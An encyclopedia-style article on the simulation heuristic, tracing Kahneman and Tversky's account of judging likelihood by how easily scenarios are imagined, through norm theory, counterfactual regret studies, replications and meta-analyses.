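# The simulation heuristic: judging likelihood by how easily a scenario is imagined

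## Kahneman and Tversky's proposal that people judge likelihood by mental simulation

The simulation heuristic is a mental shortcut in which a person judges how likely an event is, or how close it came to happening, by how easily they can imagine a way for it to happen. Someone who wonders whether two countries will go to war may try to think of a chain of events that would lead to war. War will seem likely if the chain is easy to imagine, and unlikely if it needs several strange coincidences. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the idea in *The Simulation Heuristic* (1981), a technical report for the US Office of Naval Research, and in a book chapter with the same title (1982). They called the eight-page chapter a sketch.

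In this research, a heuristic is a mental shortcut, which Kahneman described in Harvard Magazine's *Rediscovering the Unconscious* (2014) as "answering a difficult question by answering an easy one". *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) compares intuitive judgments of probability to judgments of distance. People judge how far away an object is partly by how sharply they see it. This usually works, because distant things look blurrier, but in poor visibility it makes people overestimate distances. Tversky and Kahneman thought that intuitive judgments of probability were likewise useful in general but wrong in predictable ways. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), they defined a judgmental heuristic as a strategy, "deliberate or not", that draws on assessments people make routinely as they perceive events and understand messages.

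### Recalling an instance and constructing one

The simulation heuristic grew out of the broader availability heuristic, in which people judge frequency or likelihood by how easily something comes to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, argued that people can bring something to mind either by retrieving an instance from memory or by constructing one.

To study retrieval, Kahneman and Tversky played people recorded lists of 39 names. Each list had 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Listeners who tried to recall the names remembered on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 listeners judged whether their list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

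To study judgments based on constructing instances, Tversky and Kahneman needed a task in which people had no stored instances to recall. They asked high-school students how many different committees of a given size a group of ten people could form. There are 45 possible committees of two and 45 of eight, because each choice of two members leaves a different group of eight. But small committees are much easier to construct mentally. The group can be divided into five committees of two with no shared members, while any two committees of eight share at least six. Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974 that the median estimates were 70 committees of two and 20 of eight.

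People can sense how hard the construction would be without carrying it out. In another of the 1973 experiments, participants had seven seconds to estimate how many words they could build from nine letters in two minutes. Across sixteen problems, the average estimates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of words participants produced.

All these tasks have a correct answer that someone can count, but many questions about the future do not. A particular marriage has no past endings to count, so a person wondering whether it will last may think of similar couples or try to imagine a story that ends in divorce. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge an event impossible or very unlikely when they can think of no reasonable story that leads to it, and probable when they can think of many such stories or a single compelling one. This part of the paper was speculation without experimental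 support. Eight years later, researchers were still mainly studying how people retrieve examples from memory, so Kahneman and Tversky wrote the simulation paper to draw attention to the neglected question of how people construct scenarios.

The availability heuristic therefore covers both recall and construction, and the simulation heuristic belongs to construction. Keren and Teigen (2004), in *Yet Another Look at the Heuristics and Biases Approach*, note that writers sometimes describe it as a subspecies of availability. It is also narrower than construction, which includes tasks such as forming committees from a group of people. That task only requires following a rule, whereas a simulation runs a model of how some part of the world works to produce a course of events. Recall and simulation should therefore lead to different errors. Publicity and recency make instances easier to recall,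 which is why, on Keren and Teigen's account, people overestimate the risks of terrorism and plane accidents and underestimate those of diabetes. A simulation can mislead even about an event that has never happened or been publicized, because the judgment depends on how readily a person's own model of the situation produces that event.

### How a mental simulation yields a probability

Kahneman and Tversky compared mental simulation to running a computer model. A person sets the initial conditions, either leaving the situation as it is or changing something about it. They then run the model, either leaving the outcome open to see where events lead or fixing a target and looking for a path to it. The result is an assessment of "the ease with which the model could produce different outcomes", not necessarily one finished story. The person takes this ease as a measure of the real system's propensity,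 meaning how strongly the system tends to produce each outcome.

Kahneman and Tversky likened mental simulation to Monte Carlo methods, in which a statistician runs a model thousands of times with random inputs and counts how often each result appears. The analogy shows where errors can enter. A person's model of the situation may be wrong, or the model may be right but the feeling of ease a poor measure of how likely the model makes a result. A Monte Carlo program also counts every run that reaches a result, however it gets there, while a person who has thought of one good way to reach it may well stop looking for others. Tversky and Kahneman had already suggested in 1973 that a compelling scenario makes it harder to think of alternatives.

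Kahneman and Tversky listed five kinds of judgment in which they thought people use mental simulation, with the model set up differently for each.

| Judgment | What the person sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Present conditions, outcome open | How will two friends of yours get on when they first meet? |
| Probability of a specified event | Present conditions, outcome fixed | Will the United States send troops to secure the Saudi oilfields within ten years? |
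| Conditional probability | A changed starting point, outcome open | If civil war breaks out in Saudi Arabia, what will follow? |
| Counterfactual judgment | A changed past | If Germany had had an atom bomb in February 1945, would the war have ended differently? |
| Causation | The past with the suspected cause removed | Would the couple have quarrelled even if she had not mentioned his mother? |

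Kahneman and Tversky pointed out a difficulty with the conditional case. To imagine a Saudi civil war, a person can add the war to the world as it is and change as little else as possible. Or they can first revise their whole picture of the country until a civil war there would be no surprise, and run the simulation from that point. The two starting points can lead to different answers, and the wording of the question does not specify which one to use.

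"Ease" is also not a very exact notion. In the 1973 discussion of divorce, the clue to likelihood is variously the plausibility of the scenarios, the difficulty of producing them, and their number. These can conflict, since a person may immediately think of a story they find absurd, or work for an hour to find one that convinces them. Keren and Teigen make the related complaint that the concept of simulation does not specify what makes a mental model easy to run, which leaves researchers to find out.

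The evidence in the 1981 report is also narrower than the proposal. Students read stories about a missed flight and a fatal car accident, then said who would be more upset or how the bereaved would complete the words "if only". Their answers show which alternatives to the past people find natural, but no one estimated the probability of a future event.

### What makes a scenario convincing

A scenario is a chain of events leading from a starting situation to a specified outcome. Kahneman and Tversky used terms from cross-country skiing to describe what makes a scenario good. A downhill change removes something surprising from a story, and an uphill change adds something unlikely. A good scenario runs generally downhill from the present to the outcome, with no significant uphill step. If the only path to an outcome goes through rare events and odd coincidences, people conclude that the outcome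 is improbable.

According to Kahneman and Tversky, a scenario's plausibility seems to depend much more on its weakest link than on its number of links. They cited only "informal observations" for this. If they were right, this is a serious flaw in judging likelihood by mental simulation, because each additional uncertain step lowers the probability that the whole chain will occur.

A scenario cannot include every event, so people have to choose which ones to mention. Kahneman and Tversky supposed that they choose the "joints" of the story, which are events that were hard to predict from what came before and that change what is normal afterwards. In a story about intervention in Saudi Arabia, a coup would be a joint, but a routine meeting of oil ministers would not.

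They also observed that a scenario is especially satisfying when the steps leading to its outcome were not obvious beforehand, so that filling them in makes the outcome seem more likely. This can be reasonable, because a person who learns of a way the outcome could happen that they had overlooked has a reason to think it more likely. But it is a mistake to judge the whole scenario more probable than its outcome alone. This is a case of the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone.

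### Two predicted errors

Kahneman and Tversky derived two biases from this account. They wrote that "research is lacking in this area" and proposed both biases as hypotheses, without data.

Kahneman and Tversky expected people to favour outcomes that come about through dramatic turning points and to underestimate the likelihood of those produced by slow, incremental change, because gradual change has no distinct turning points to imagine. A firm collapsing when a fraud comes to light makes a better story than a firm losing 1% of its customers every month, even though the second firm loses about 70% of them in ten years.

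They also expected people to favour an outcome with one plausible path over an outcome with a multitude of unlikely ones. Some arithmetic shows how large this error could be. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and suppose the steps are independent. The chance that all ten succeed is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

If every step in a plan is 90% likely to succeed, a planner who judges the plan by its weakest step will put its chance of success at 90%. With twenty such steps, each independent of the others, the actual chance is about 12%.

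Now suppose that an outcome can come about by fifty separate routes, each with a chance of 1%, again independent. The chance that at least one of them occurs is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.40.

Each route to this outcome seems very unlikely when a person pictures it, and none makes a convincing story. Yet the outcome is somewhat more likely than the ten-step plan going smoothly.

These figures assume that the steps and routes are independent. The chance of complete success can rise as high as 90% if the ten steps tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance of the outcome can fall as low as 1% if all fifty routes depend on the same rare condition. At those extremes, judging by the weakest link or the single best route gives the correct answer, so whether intuition is wrong depends on how the parts are related.

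Kahneman and Tversky were most worried about planning. A plan is a series of plausible steps, and the planner can reasonably expect each one to go as intended. But a plan can fail in many ways, even if the planner has no particular reason to expect any one of them. If a plan faces 300 independent threats, each with a 1% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is about 95%.

There was already some evidence of error in this direction. In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman described a study by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between bets on drawing marbles from a bag. Most preferred betting on seven red marbles in a row from a bag with 90% red, which has a probability of 0.48, to a bet with an even chance. Most also preferred the even chance to betting on at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag with 10% red, which has a probability of 0.52. They overestimated the chance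 that a series of events would all happen and underestimated the chance of an outcome that could happen in many ways. But people can bet on marbles without imagining a story, and Tversky and Kahneman explained the result in 1974 by anchoring, in which people start from the probability of a single draw and adjust it too little. Anchoring alone could produce this pattern, so the bets support the predicted direction of the error but don't show that simulation causes it. Tversky and Kahneman later cited Bar-Hillel's work when they repeated the warning about scenarios in 1983.

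### When ease is a sound guide

How easily people can imagine an outcome is often a good clue to how likely it is. Tversky and Kahneman held that lifelong experience teaches people that likely occurrences are easier to imagine than unlikely ones. People build their mental models largely from what they have seen happen, so outcomes that are easy to simulate are often likely. For example, if someone has known two friends for years and can easily picture them bickering within ten minutes of meeting each other, that is some evidence that they would.

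Ease of imagining is a weaker clue to likelihood when people have little experience to draw on. The geographer R. W. Kates, whom Tversky and Kahneman quoted, found that managers of flood plains seemed to treat the size of recent floods as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about. Tversky and Kahneman connected this with an inability to imagine floods unlike any that had occurred. The clue is also weaker when many factors interact, because people tend to vary the one or two most obvious factors and hold the rest fixed. In Tversky and Kahneman's view, this is why computer models of interacting processes so often give results that nobody expected. Chess players similarly treat the opponent's strategy as fixed while they work out their own, then discover new possibilities when they switch sides.

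How easily people imagine a scenario can also change when its actual likelihood does not. In their 1974 article, Tversky and Kahneman gave the example of an adventurous expedition. If the difficulties it could not cope with are described vividly enough, the expedition will seem exceedingly dangerous, regardless of how likely those difficulties are. If some of the dangers are hard to conceive of or do not occur to anyone, people may grossly underestimate the risk. John Stuart Mill had warned of both errors in the nineteenth century. Keren and Teigen point out that he considered it a fallacy to think that what people cannot conceive cannot exist, or that what they conceive most easily is most likely to be true.

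In their 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman still accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, and help set bounds on its probability. But they objected to using scenarios as the main way to estimate that probability.

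## Undoing the past, regret and norm theory

Kahneman and Tversky began their research on mental simulation with counterfactuals, which are imagined alternatives to things that have already happened. In their first story, Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a limousine to the airport, get stuck in traffic, and arrive 30 minutes after both their flights were due to leave. Mr Crane learns that his flight left on time, while Mr Tees learns that his was delayed and left only five minutes ago. Nearly all the students asked (96%) said Mr Tees was more upset.

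The two men have lost the same thing, and both had expected to miss their flights, so disappointed expectations cannot explain the difference. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that each man tests in his mind how close he came to catching his plane. Mr Tees only has to imagine saving five minutes, but Mr Crane has to imagine saving thirty. The easily imagined alternative then acts like an expectation, and Mr Tees is disappointed that it didn't happen. They thought regret, frustration, and some cases of grief, envy and indignation arise this way. Ease of imagining was their explanation for the students' answers, but they did not measure how easily anyone imagined catching a plane.

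They also noted that this explanation is odd, since Mr Crane can presumably imagine a unicorn but supposedly finds it hard to imagine avoiding a 30-minute delay. Something must constrain which alternatives people find natural, and their next study looked for those constraints.

### How people undo a fatal accident

Kahneman and Tversky had students read about Mr Jones, a banking executive killed while driving home from work. He brakes for an amber light he could easily have driven through. When the light changes he sets off, and a truck driven by a teenage boy on drugs rams his car. In one version, Mr Jones left work at his regular time but took an unusual route along the shore to enjoy the view. In the other, he took his regular route but left early to do some chores. The students wrote how his family and friends might have completed the thought "If only...", and Kahneman and Tversky tallied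 the first change each student made.

| What the student changed | Unusual route, regular time | Regular route, unusual time |
|---|---|---|
| Route | 33 | 8 |
| Time of departure | 2 | 16 |
| Mr Jones's behaviour at the amber light | 14 | 19 |
| The boy's presence | 13 | 18 |
| Other | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 65 | 62 |

The text of the 1981 report gives group sizes of 62 and 61, which differ from these totals by too little to affect the pattern. Of the 59 students who changed the route or the time, 49 changed whichever had been unusual that day back to normal. The tendency was much stronger for the route (33 of 35) than for the time (16 of 24). When Mr Jones left early, more students changed his behaviour at the light than his departure, so unusualness is only one of the things that guide what people undo.

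Kahneman and Tversky proposed that the mental distance from an exception to the norm is shorter than the distance back, just as a skier can descend a slope much faster than climb it. Putting Mr Jones back on his regular route is a downhill change, while sending him along the shore on an ordinary day is an uphill one.

They also described horizontal changes, which replace one arbitrary value with another that is equally likely. Mr Jones would have crossed safely if he had reached the junction two or three seconds earlier, but no student mentioned this. Yet the least likely part of the story was that the two vehicles met at that exact moment. If people undid accidents by removing the least probable of the necessary conditions, the students would have changed the timing by a few seconds. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that how people undo an event does not perfectly follow prior probability,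 meaning how likely each part of the story was beforehand.

Few students removed the boy, even though his driving caused the crash. Kahneman and Tversky explained this with a focus rule: people tend to change something about the person they are attending to. To test the rule, they wrote a new ending in which the boy, Tom, quarrels with his father, grabs the car keys from the living-room table and drives off. All the students read the same events, but some completed "If only..." for Tom's relatives and others for Mr Jones's. Of those who answered for Tom's relatives, 68% removed Tom from the scene, most often by imagining that the keys were not on the table. Only 28% of those who answered for Mr Jones's relatives mentioned Tom at all.

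### Norm theory

In *Norm Theory* (1986), Kahneman and the psychologist Dale Miller developed these findings into a theory of what makes an event seem normal. They proposed that people compare an event with alternatives it brings to mind after it has happened, as well as with expectations they formed beforehand. Some of these alternatives are memories of similar events, and others are counterfactuals that the person constructs on the spot. An event seems abnormal if different outcomes come to mind easily, and normal if it mostly brings to mind events like itself.

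An event can seem normal even if no one expected it. Kahneman and Miller described a restaurant guest who winces at the first taste of the soup. If a second guest then tastes the same soup and stifles a cry, someone watching from the next table will not be surprised. They may not have predicted the cry, but it makes sense because it reminds them of the wince.

Kahneman and Miller also gave normality a mathematical form. Suppose that a commuter arrives home at time x, and that this brings to mind various other arrivals, real and imagined. Each adds some availability to the times near it, and A(x) is the total availability of time x. The normality of x is then

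N(x) = A(x) / A_max,

where A_max is the availability of the time that comes to mind most strongly. The most available time therefore has a normality of 1.

Normality does not follow the rules of probability. The probabilities of all possible arrival times must add up to 1, so if late arrivals become more probable, other arrivals must become less so. But remembering another late arrival can make lateness more normal without making punctuality less normal, provided that the most available time stays as available as before. Adding a detail to an event can also make it seem more normal. News that the favourite lost the first set of a tennis match brings to mind the favourite winning that set. News that the favourite lost the set but won the match may be less surprising, although it is less probable. Kahneman and Miller suggested that confusing normality with probability might contribute to some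 cases of the conjunction fallacy.

Norm theory predicts which alternatives come to mind from which features of an event people change most readily. People changed exceptions more easily than routines, as in the story of Mr Jones, and effects more easily than causes. In one experiment, participants saw the body weights and best lifts of ten weightlifters and could correct the entry for the tenth, who did not fit the pattern. Of those who changed one number, 86% changed the weight he lifted (the effect) rather than his body weight (the cause).

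If exceptions are easier to undo, people should feel worse when a misfortune follows unusual behaviour than when it follows routine, a prediction known as the exceptionality effect. Kahneman and Miller tested it with a story about two drivers who each picked up a hitchhiker and were robbed by him. Mr Jones almost never picked up hitchhikers, while Mr Smith often did. Of 138 participants, 88% expected Mr Jones to feel greater regret. But 77% thought that other people would criticize Mr Smith more, so participants were not just inferring regret from blame. In another story, two men had similar car accidents, one on his regular route home and the other on a route he took only for a change of scenery. Of 92 participants, 82% thought that the man on the unusual route would be more upset.

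A weakness of norm theory is that "normal" can mean several things. *What is normal?* (Feldman, 2019) distinguishes what a person usually does, what the situation calls for, and what other people generally do. The hitchhiker story mixes these, since Mr Jones broke his own habit while Mr Smith's habit was unusual in society. Feldman tested the distinction with stories about two football coaches who both lost a match, one after changing his team and the other after leaving it unchanged. People usually expect more regret after action than after inaction, but they expected more from the coach who had done nothing when the story was set in a society that valued action and both teams had lost their previous game. Norm theory can explain this result, but it could also have explained the opposite one, unless the researcher specifies in advance which kind of normality should matter.

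### How well the exceptionality effect has held up

Kutscher and Feldman (2018), in *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret*, repeated the classic studies with 684 participants in two experiments. They preregistered both, publishing their methods and predictions before collecting data. The first experiment, with 342 participants, included the hitchhiker and driving-route stories. 92% expected more regret from the driver who rarely took hitchhikers, and 81% thought the man on the unusual route would be more upset. Both figures are very close to those from 1986.

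Kutscher and Feldman also tried to replicate a study by Miller and McFarland about a man shot and wounded during a shop robbery. In the original, participants recommended over $100,000 more in compensation if he was there only because his regular shop was closed. The difference was 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread). In the two replications, it was only 0.09 and 0.05, and neither result was statistically significant. Miller and McFarland had not published the story's exact wording, so Kutscher and Feldman had to reconstruct it, and some lost detail might explain the failure. But their participants did expect the man to feel more regret when he was not at his regular shop, by 0.50 and 0.56 standard deviations. Their version therefore produced an exceptionality effect on expected regret, but not on compensation.

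Fillon, Kutscher and Feldman (2020), in *Impact of past behavior normality*, combined the results of 48 studies. They measured the effect with Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two average ratings in standard deviations:

g = c × (average after exceptional behaviour − average after routine behaviour) / standard deviation.

The factor c is slightly below 1 and corrects for a tendency to overestimate the effect in small samples. In 35 experiments where participants judged one case at a time, usually with a different group for each case, g was 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.79. If ratings follow a bell curve, this means the average rating after exceptional behaviour is higher than about 73% of the ratings after routine behaviour.

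In 13 studies that showed both cases side by side, g was 1.98. Fillon and colleagues thought that these studies probably overestimate the effect, because they create an artificial contrast between two people whose stories differ in only one respect. In everyday life, people rarely see two such cases together. Asking participants to choose between two people can also inflate g. If every participant thinks Mr Tees is slightly more upset than Mr Crane, all of them will choose Mr Tees, and converting that choice into g gives a very large number even though no one thinks the difference is large. The original missed-flight, hitchhiker and driving-route studies all used this design, so their high percentages measure how widely people share an intuition, not how strong the effect is.

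The average could also be too high if researchers published the studies that found an effect but not the others. Fillon and colleagues checked for this with several methods. One, trim-and-fill, estimates how many studies are missing from an uneven spread of results, and it added eight with weaker or opposite effects. Most of the methods still gave an overall effect between 0.55 and 0.60. The average was also almost the same in 30 published experiments (0.60) as in five unpublished ones (0.61). They found no clear support for publication bias, but they had only five unpublished experiments, and they could not make this comparison for the side-by-side studies because all 13 had been published.

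It is less clear that ease of undoing causes the extra regret. In the separate analyses, exceptional behaviour had an effect of 0.66 on regret and other negative feelings, but only 0.39 on counterfactual thoughts. Fillon and colleagues pointed out that if such thoughts were the only cause of the regret, the effect on the thoughts should be at least as large. The figure for counterfactual thoughts comes from just five experiments and the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. Fillon and colleagues also expected a larger effect when someone broke a stricter routine but did not find one, though they had few studies for that comparison too. The average for victim compensation was also 0.39, which is hard to reconcile with the two failed replications.

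### Why people imagine what might have been

Norm theory describes which alternatives come to mind, but not what people gain from thinking about them. *Counterfactual Thinking* (De Brigard, 2025) traces the main account of these benefits to Roese and Olson's 1995 functional theory. They held that imagining a better outcome helps people prepare for the future, often through regret. A footballer who thinks "if I had aimed more to the left, I would have scored" may aim better next time. Imagining a worse outcome offers comfort, as when someone walks away from a car crash and thinks how much worse it could have been.

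Later researchers found that imagining a better alternative does not always produce regret, nor a worse one relief. In a revised theory from 2017, Roese and Epstude proposed that a counterfactual can guide later behaviour directly through its content, or indirectly through the emotion and motivation it produces. De Brigard describes recent accounts in which people favour possibilities that seem both likely and valuable. If these accounts are right, an alternative may come to mind easily because it would have been good, which makes ease a less reliable clue to how likely it was.

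Most of this evidence comes from people reading about strangers. De Brigard cites a 2007 study by Girotto and colleagues in which people were imagining how events could have gone differently. Readers of a story tended to change the character's controllable actions, while people who had been in the situation themselves tended to change outside circumstances. Someone who actually missed a flight by five minutes might therefore think about the traffic rather than about leaving home earlier.

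### Closeness is different from probability

The ease of undoing an outcome measures how close the alternative feels, not how probable it was beforehand. Mr Crane and Mr Tees had the same reason to expect to miss their flights, but Mr Tees seems to have come closer to catching his. Kahneman and Miller report that participants in the original robbery study judged the chance of being shot to be very low and no different in the two shops, but awarded different compensation. When Kutscher and Feldman asked whether each driver's accident was "just a random coincidence", the average answers were 5.74 and 5.67 on a seven-point scale, which is not a statistically significant difference. Yet most of the same participants thought that the driver on the unusual route would be more upset.

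Researchers can study closeness directly through the word "almost." Kahneman and Varey, in *Propensities and Counterfactuals* (1990, reprinted 2008), argued that "X almost happened" states a fact about the history of this world, not an alternative one. Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum (2016), in *Understanding "almost"*, explain Kahneman and Varey's distinction between disposition and propensity with a penalty kick. A reliable penalty taker has a strong disposition to score before the kick begins. Once the ball is heading for the post, it has a propensity to miss. On Kahneman and Varey's view, people say the player almost missed because of where the ball went, and the player's usual record makes little difference.

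Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum showed participants drawings of balls that had fallen short of a target, some with a wall in front of the target. Participants' ratings of whether the ball "almost reached" the target correlated at 0.94 with a model of how much harder the throw would have had to be, and at 0.82 with the remaining distance. Adding a line about whether the thrower normally succeeded made no difference. But in a darts experiment that showed each player's practice throws, participants were more willing to say that a player almost hit the centre if the player had practised badly. This is the opposite of what one would expect if "almost" expressed the prior probability of a hit. Perhaps people find a miss more worth mentioning when they expected a hit.

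When asked about closeness in other ways, people do take probability into account. The Psychonomic Society's *May the odds be ever in your favor!* describes experiments by Doan, Denison and Friedman with losing scratch cards. A card won if its buyer uncovered four matching shapes, but each buyer had uncovered three matching shapes and one that did not match. The researchers then revealed how many matching shapes were left among the unscratched spots. If none were left, the buyer could never have won. Participants agreed much more that the buyer "almost" won when one matching shape was left than when none were, but a second or third made little further difference. Their agreement that the buyer "easily could have" won rose fairly evenly with each additional shape. *Up and down* (Friedman, 2024) reports that this difference between "almost" and "easily could have" holds whether people compare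 reality with a better or a worse alternative.

How close an alternative came to happening may also affect how probable it seems in hindsight. Covey and Zhang (2014), in *The effect of dynamic proximity cues on counterfactual plausibility*, cite their earlier finding that people thought the loser of a basketball-throwing contest had been more likely to win if the margin was one point rather than fifteen. This judgment may be reasonable, because a narrow defeat is also evidence that the players were evenly matched.

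## Experiments on whether imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier

Before Kahneman and Tversky named the simulation heuristic, psychologists were already testing whether imagining a future event makes it seem likelier. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment run shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, in which 97 undergraduates were asked to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance of winning than those who imagined a Ford victory did.

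In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined the previous year's college football champions having a good season or a bad one. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would get into a major bowl game, a prestigious match at the end of the season. But imagining had no effect on predictions of the team's record for the season. This is puzzling, because a team usually earns its place in a bowl game by having a good record.

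Earlier researchers had found that explaining a hypothetical event makes it seem likelier, and thought this was because people create causal connections as they explain it. Carroll suggested that explaining an event might just make it easier to imagine. To test this, Carroll asked some students to explain the election outcome as well as imagine it, and their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it. This is weak evidence against the causal account, because it is hard to picture Carter winning without thinking of a reason he would. Students who only imagined his victory may therefore have explained it to themselves too.

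In 1982, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter extended this research to events in people's own lives, with 206 students and 79 homeowners. Students who imagined winning a contest or getting arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it. The students may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. This is less of a concern for the homeowners, who were spending their own money. But imagining cable television may have made them want it more without changing how likely they thought they were to get it.

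### When an event is hard to imagine

If people judge likelihood by ease of imagining, trying to imagine something difficult should make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested this with descriptions of a disease in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, first published in 1985). Some students read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the same symptoms, those who imagined having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease, and those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought they were less likely to catch it.

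This is the most important early result for the simulation heuristic because it counts against the idea that imagining an event makes it seem likelier just by drawing attention to it. If that were so, imagining either set of symptoms should have raised the judged likelihood of the disease, but the judged likelihood dropped when the symptoms were hard to imagine. A student who struggles to picture an inflamed liver has both a feeling of difficulty and a poor picture of the disease, and the drop could have come from either.

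### Imagining the same event several times

People can also make an event easier to imagine by imagining it repeatedly. In a 1983 study by Anderson, the more often people imagined doing something, such as donating blood, the more strongly they believed they would do it. Anderson attributed this to the event becoming easier to imagine. Szpunar and Schacter pointed out in *Get Real* (2013) that no one had shown that ease caused the effect of repetition, so they measured how easily people imagined events.

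Researchers asked 30 Boston University students to list people, places and objects they knew, then combined these at random. A student might get a particular friend, Fenway Park and a cell phone. A week later, the students had 12.5 seconds per combination to imagine an event involving it that could happen to them within five years. Each student imagined 90 events: 30 positive, 30 negative and 30 neutral. The next day they imagined half of the events three times, took a ten-minute break, then imagined all 90 and rated them. By the end, they had imagined each event either once or four times that day.

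In *Coming to Grips With the Past*, De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) used almost the same procedure for counterfactuals. Students recalled events from their own lives and imagined them turning out better, worse, or different but no better or worse. One student remembered missing a film because a friend's credit card didn't work, and imagined that it had worked. The analysis covered 30 of the 37 students because the other seven had too few counterfactuals that were new to them.

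The table gives the average ratings from both studies on scales from 1 to 5.

| Imagined event | Ease, once | Ease, four times | Plausibility, once | Plausibility, four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future, positive | 3.04 | 4.02 | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Future, negative | 3.04 | 3.98 | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Future, neutral | 3.04 | 3.77 | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| Past, changed for the better | 3.52 | 3.96 | 2.89 | 2.59 |
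| Past, changed for the worse | 3.68 | 4.08 | 3.02 | 2.86 |
| Past, neutral change | 3.29 | 3.85 | 3.93 | 3.86 |

Repetition made every kind of event easier to imagine. It also made positive and negative future events seem more plausible, but the small rise for neutral ones was not statistically significant, and counterfactuals seemed less plausible overall. So making an event easier to imagine is not enough to make it seem more plausible.

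The results for future events still suggest a bias. Half of the students in Szpunar and Schacter's study also estimated how many of their daily experiences over the next five years would be neutral, positive or negative. On average, they expected 44% to be neutral, 38% positive and 18% negative. Their plausibility ratings followed the same order after they had imagined events once. After they had imagined events four times, all three kinds seemed about equally plausible, although the students had learned nothing new about their futures.

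Szpunar and Schacter also compared how much each student's ratings changed with repetition. Students whose plausibility ratings for emotional events rose more also tended to have larger increases in ease (a correlation of 0.42), detail (0.38) and arousal, meaning how stirring the event felt (0.59). With 30 students, these estimates are too imprecise to show whether ease or arousal matters more (the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.07 to 0.68 for ease and 0.29 to 0.78 for arousal). The correlations also don't show what caused the rise in plausibility, as Szpunar and Schacter acknowledged. They noted that many earlier experiments had also used emotional events, such as crimes, illnesses and elections, so emotion may have contributed to those results too.

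Demand effects are less likely here than in the early experiments, because Szpunar and Schacter presented the final session as a memory test and interviews afterwards indicated that this had hidden its purpose. The rating scale is a bigger limitation. The researchers asked about plausibility because they feared that students would rate the likelihood of such specific events near the bottom of any scale. But an event can be plausible and still very unlikely, such as meeting a particular friend at Fenway Park next Tuesday. The rise from 2.27 to 2.77 therefore doesn't show how much the students' probability estimates changed, if at all.

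### Why counterfactuals become less plausible

De Brigard and colleagues suggested that people judge how plausible a counterfactual is by comparing it with what really happened. The counterfactual seems plausible at first because it differs from the memory in only one or two ways. As people imagine it again, they add details and notice more differences from the real event, so it seems less plausible. A future event has no real version to compare it with, so added detail doesn't make it seem less plausible in the same way.

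Stanley, Stewart and De Brigard (2017), in *Counterfactual Plausibility and Comparative Similarity*, tested part of this explanation and found that people thought a counterfactual was more plausible when it seemed more similar to the original memory. Stanley and colleagues described the 2013 result differently, writing that repetition made counterfactuals seem less novel and therefore less plausible. The 2013 ratings don't clearly support this, since repetition had no significant effect on novelty. But that analysis left out any counterfactual that students rated as familiar, which would make such an effect harder to detect.

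More recent experiments also provide evidence against the idea that counterfactuals seem plausible because they feel easy to imagine. Morales-Torres, Miceli and De Brigard (2026), in *Plausibility in episodic counterfactual thinking does not depend on the difficulty*, ran three experiments with 91, 468 and 77 participants. In the first, plausibility was related to both difficulty and vividness but did not depend solely on either. In the other two, people tended to think of the most plausible and vivid alternatives first, but the later ones were no harder to imagine. Morales-Torres and colleagues concluded that plausibility does not depend on how difficult an alternative feels to imagine. Their participants imagined changes to their own pasts, so this conclusion may not hold for future events.

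### Felt ease and the content of thoughts

The same ambiguity affects research on recall. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with recorded names, listeners may have judged by how easily the famous names came to mind, or just by how many they remembered.

Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, tested whether people judge themselves by how many examples they recall or by how easily they recall them. They asked 40 female students to describe either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively, or the same number when they had behaved unassertively. Most people can easily think of eight or nine examples but struggle to find more than ten. The students then rated their own assertiveness on a ten-point scale. Those who described six assertive acts rated themselves at 6.3 on average, while those who described twelve rated themselves at 5.2. The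 pattern reversed for unassertive acts, with average ratings of 5.2 after six examples and 6.2 after twelve.

The students who listed twelve examples seem to have reasoned that they couldn't be very assertive if examples were so hard to find. If they had judged by content alone, twelve assertive acts should have been more convincing than six. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), but a second experiment with 158 students found the same pattern (p < 0.02). To check whether students who needed twelve examples had resorted to weak ones, Schwarz and colleagues had two judges rate the last two examples on a sample of the lists. Those on the longer lists were rated at least as strong as those on the shorter lists.

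In a third experiment, 78 students listened to music while they recalled examples. Schwarz and colleagues led some of them to believe that the music was responsible for how easy or hard the task felt. These students rated themselves as more assertive after recalling twelve examples of assertive behavior (4.8) than after recalling six (3.9). The other students showed the original pattern, rating themselves 4.5 after twelve examples and 5.6 after six. People therefore seem to use a feeling of ease as evidence when they think it comes from the thing they are judging, and to discount it when they have another explanation.

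Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 582 results from 263 studies of this kind. Asking for many examples rather than a few had a medium-sized effect on judgments. How easy the task felt accounted for between a third and a half of that effect, and less when they allowed for measurement error. They also found signs of publication bias, and correcting for it could reduce the overall effect by up to a third.

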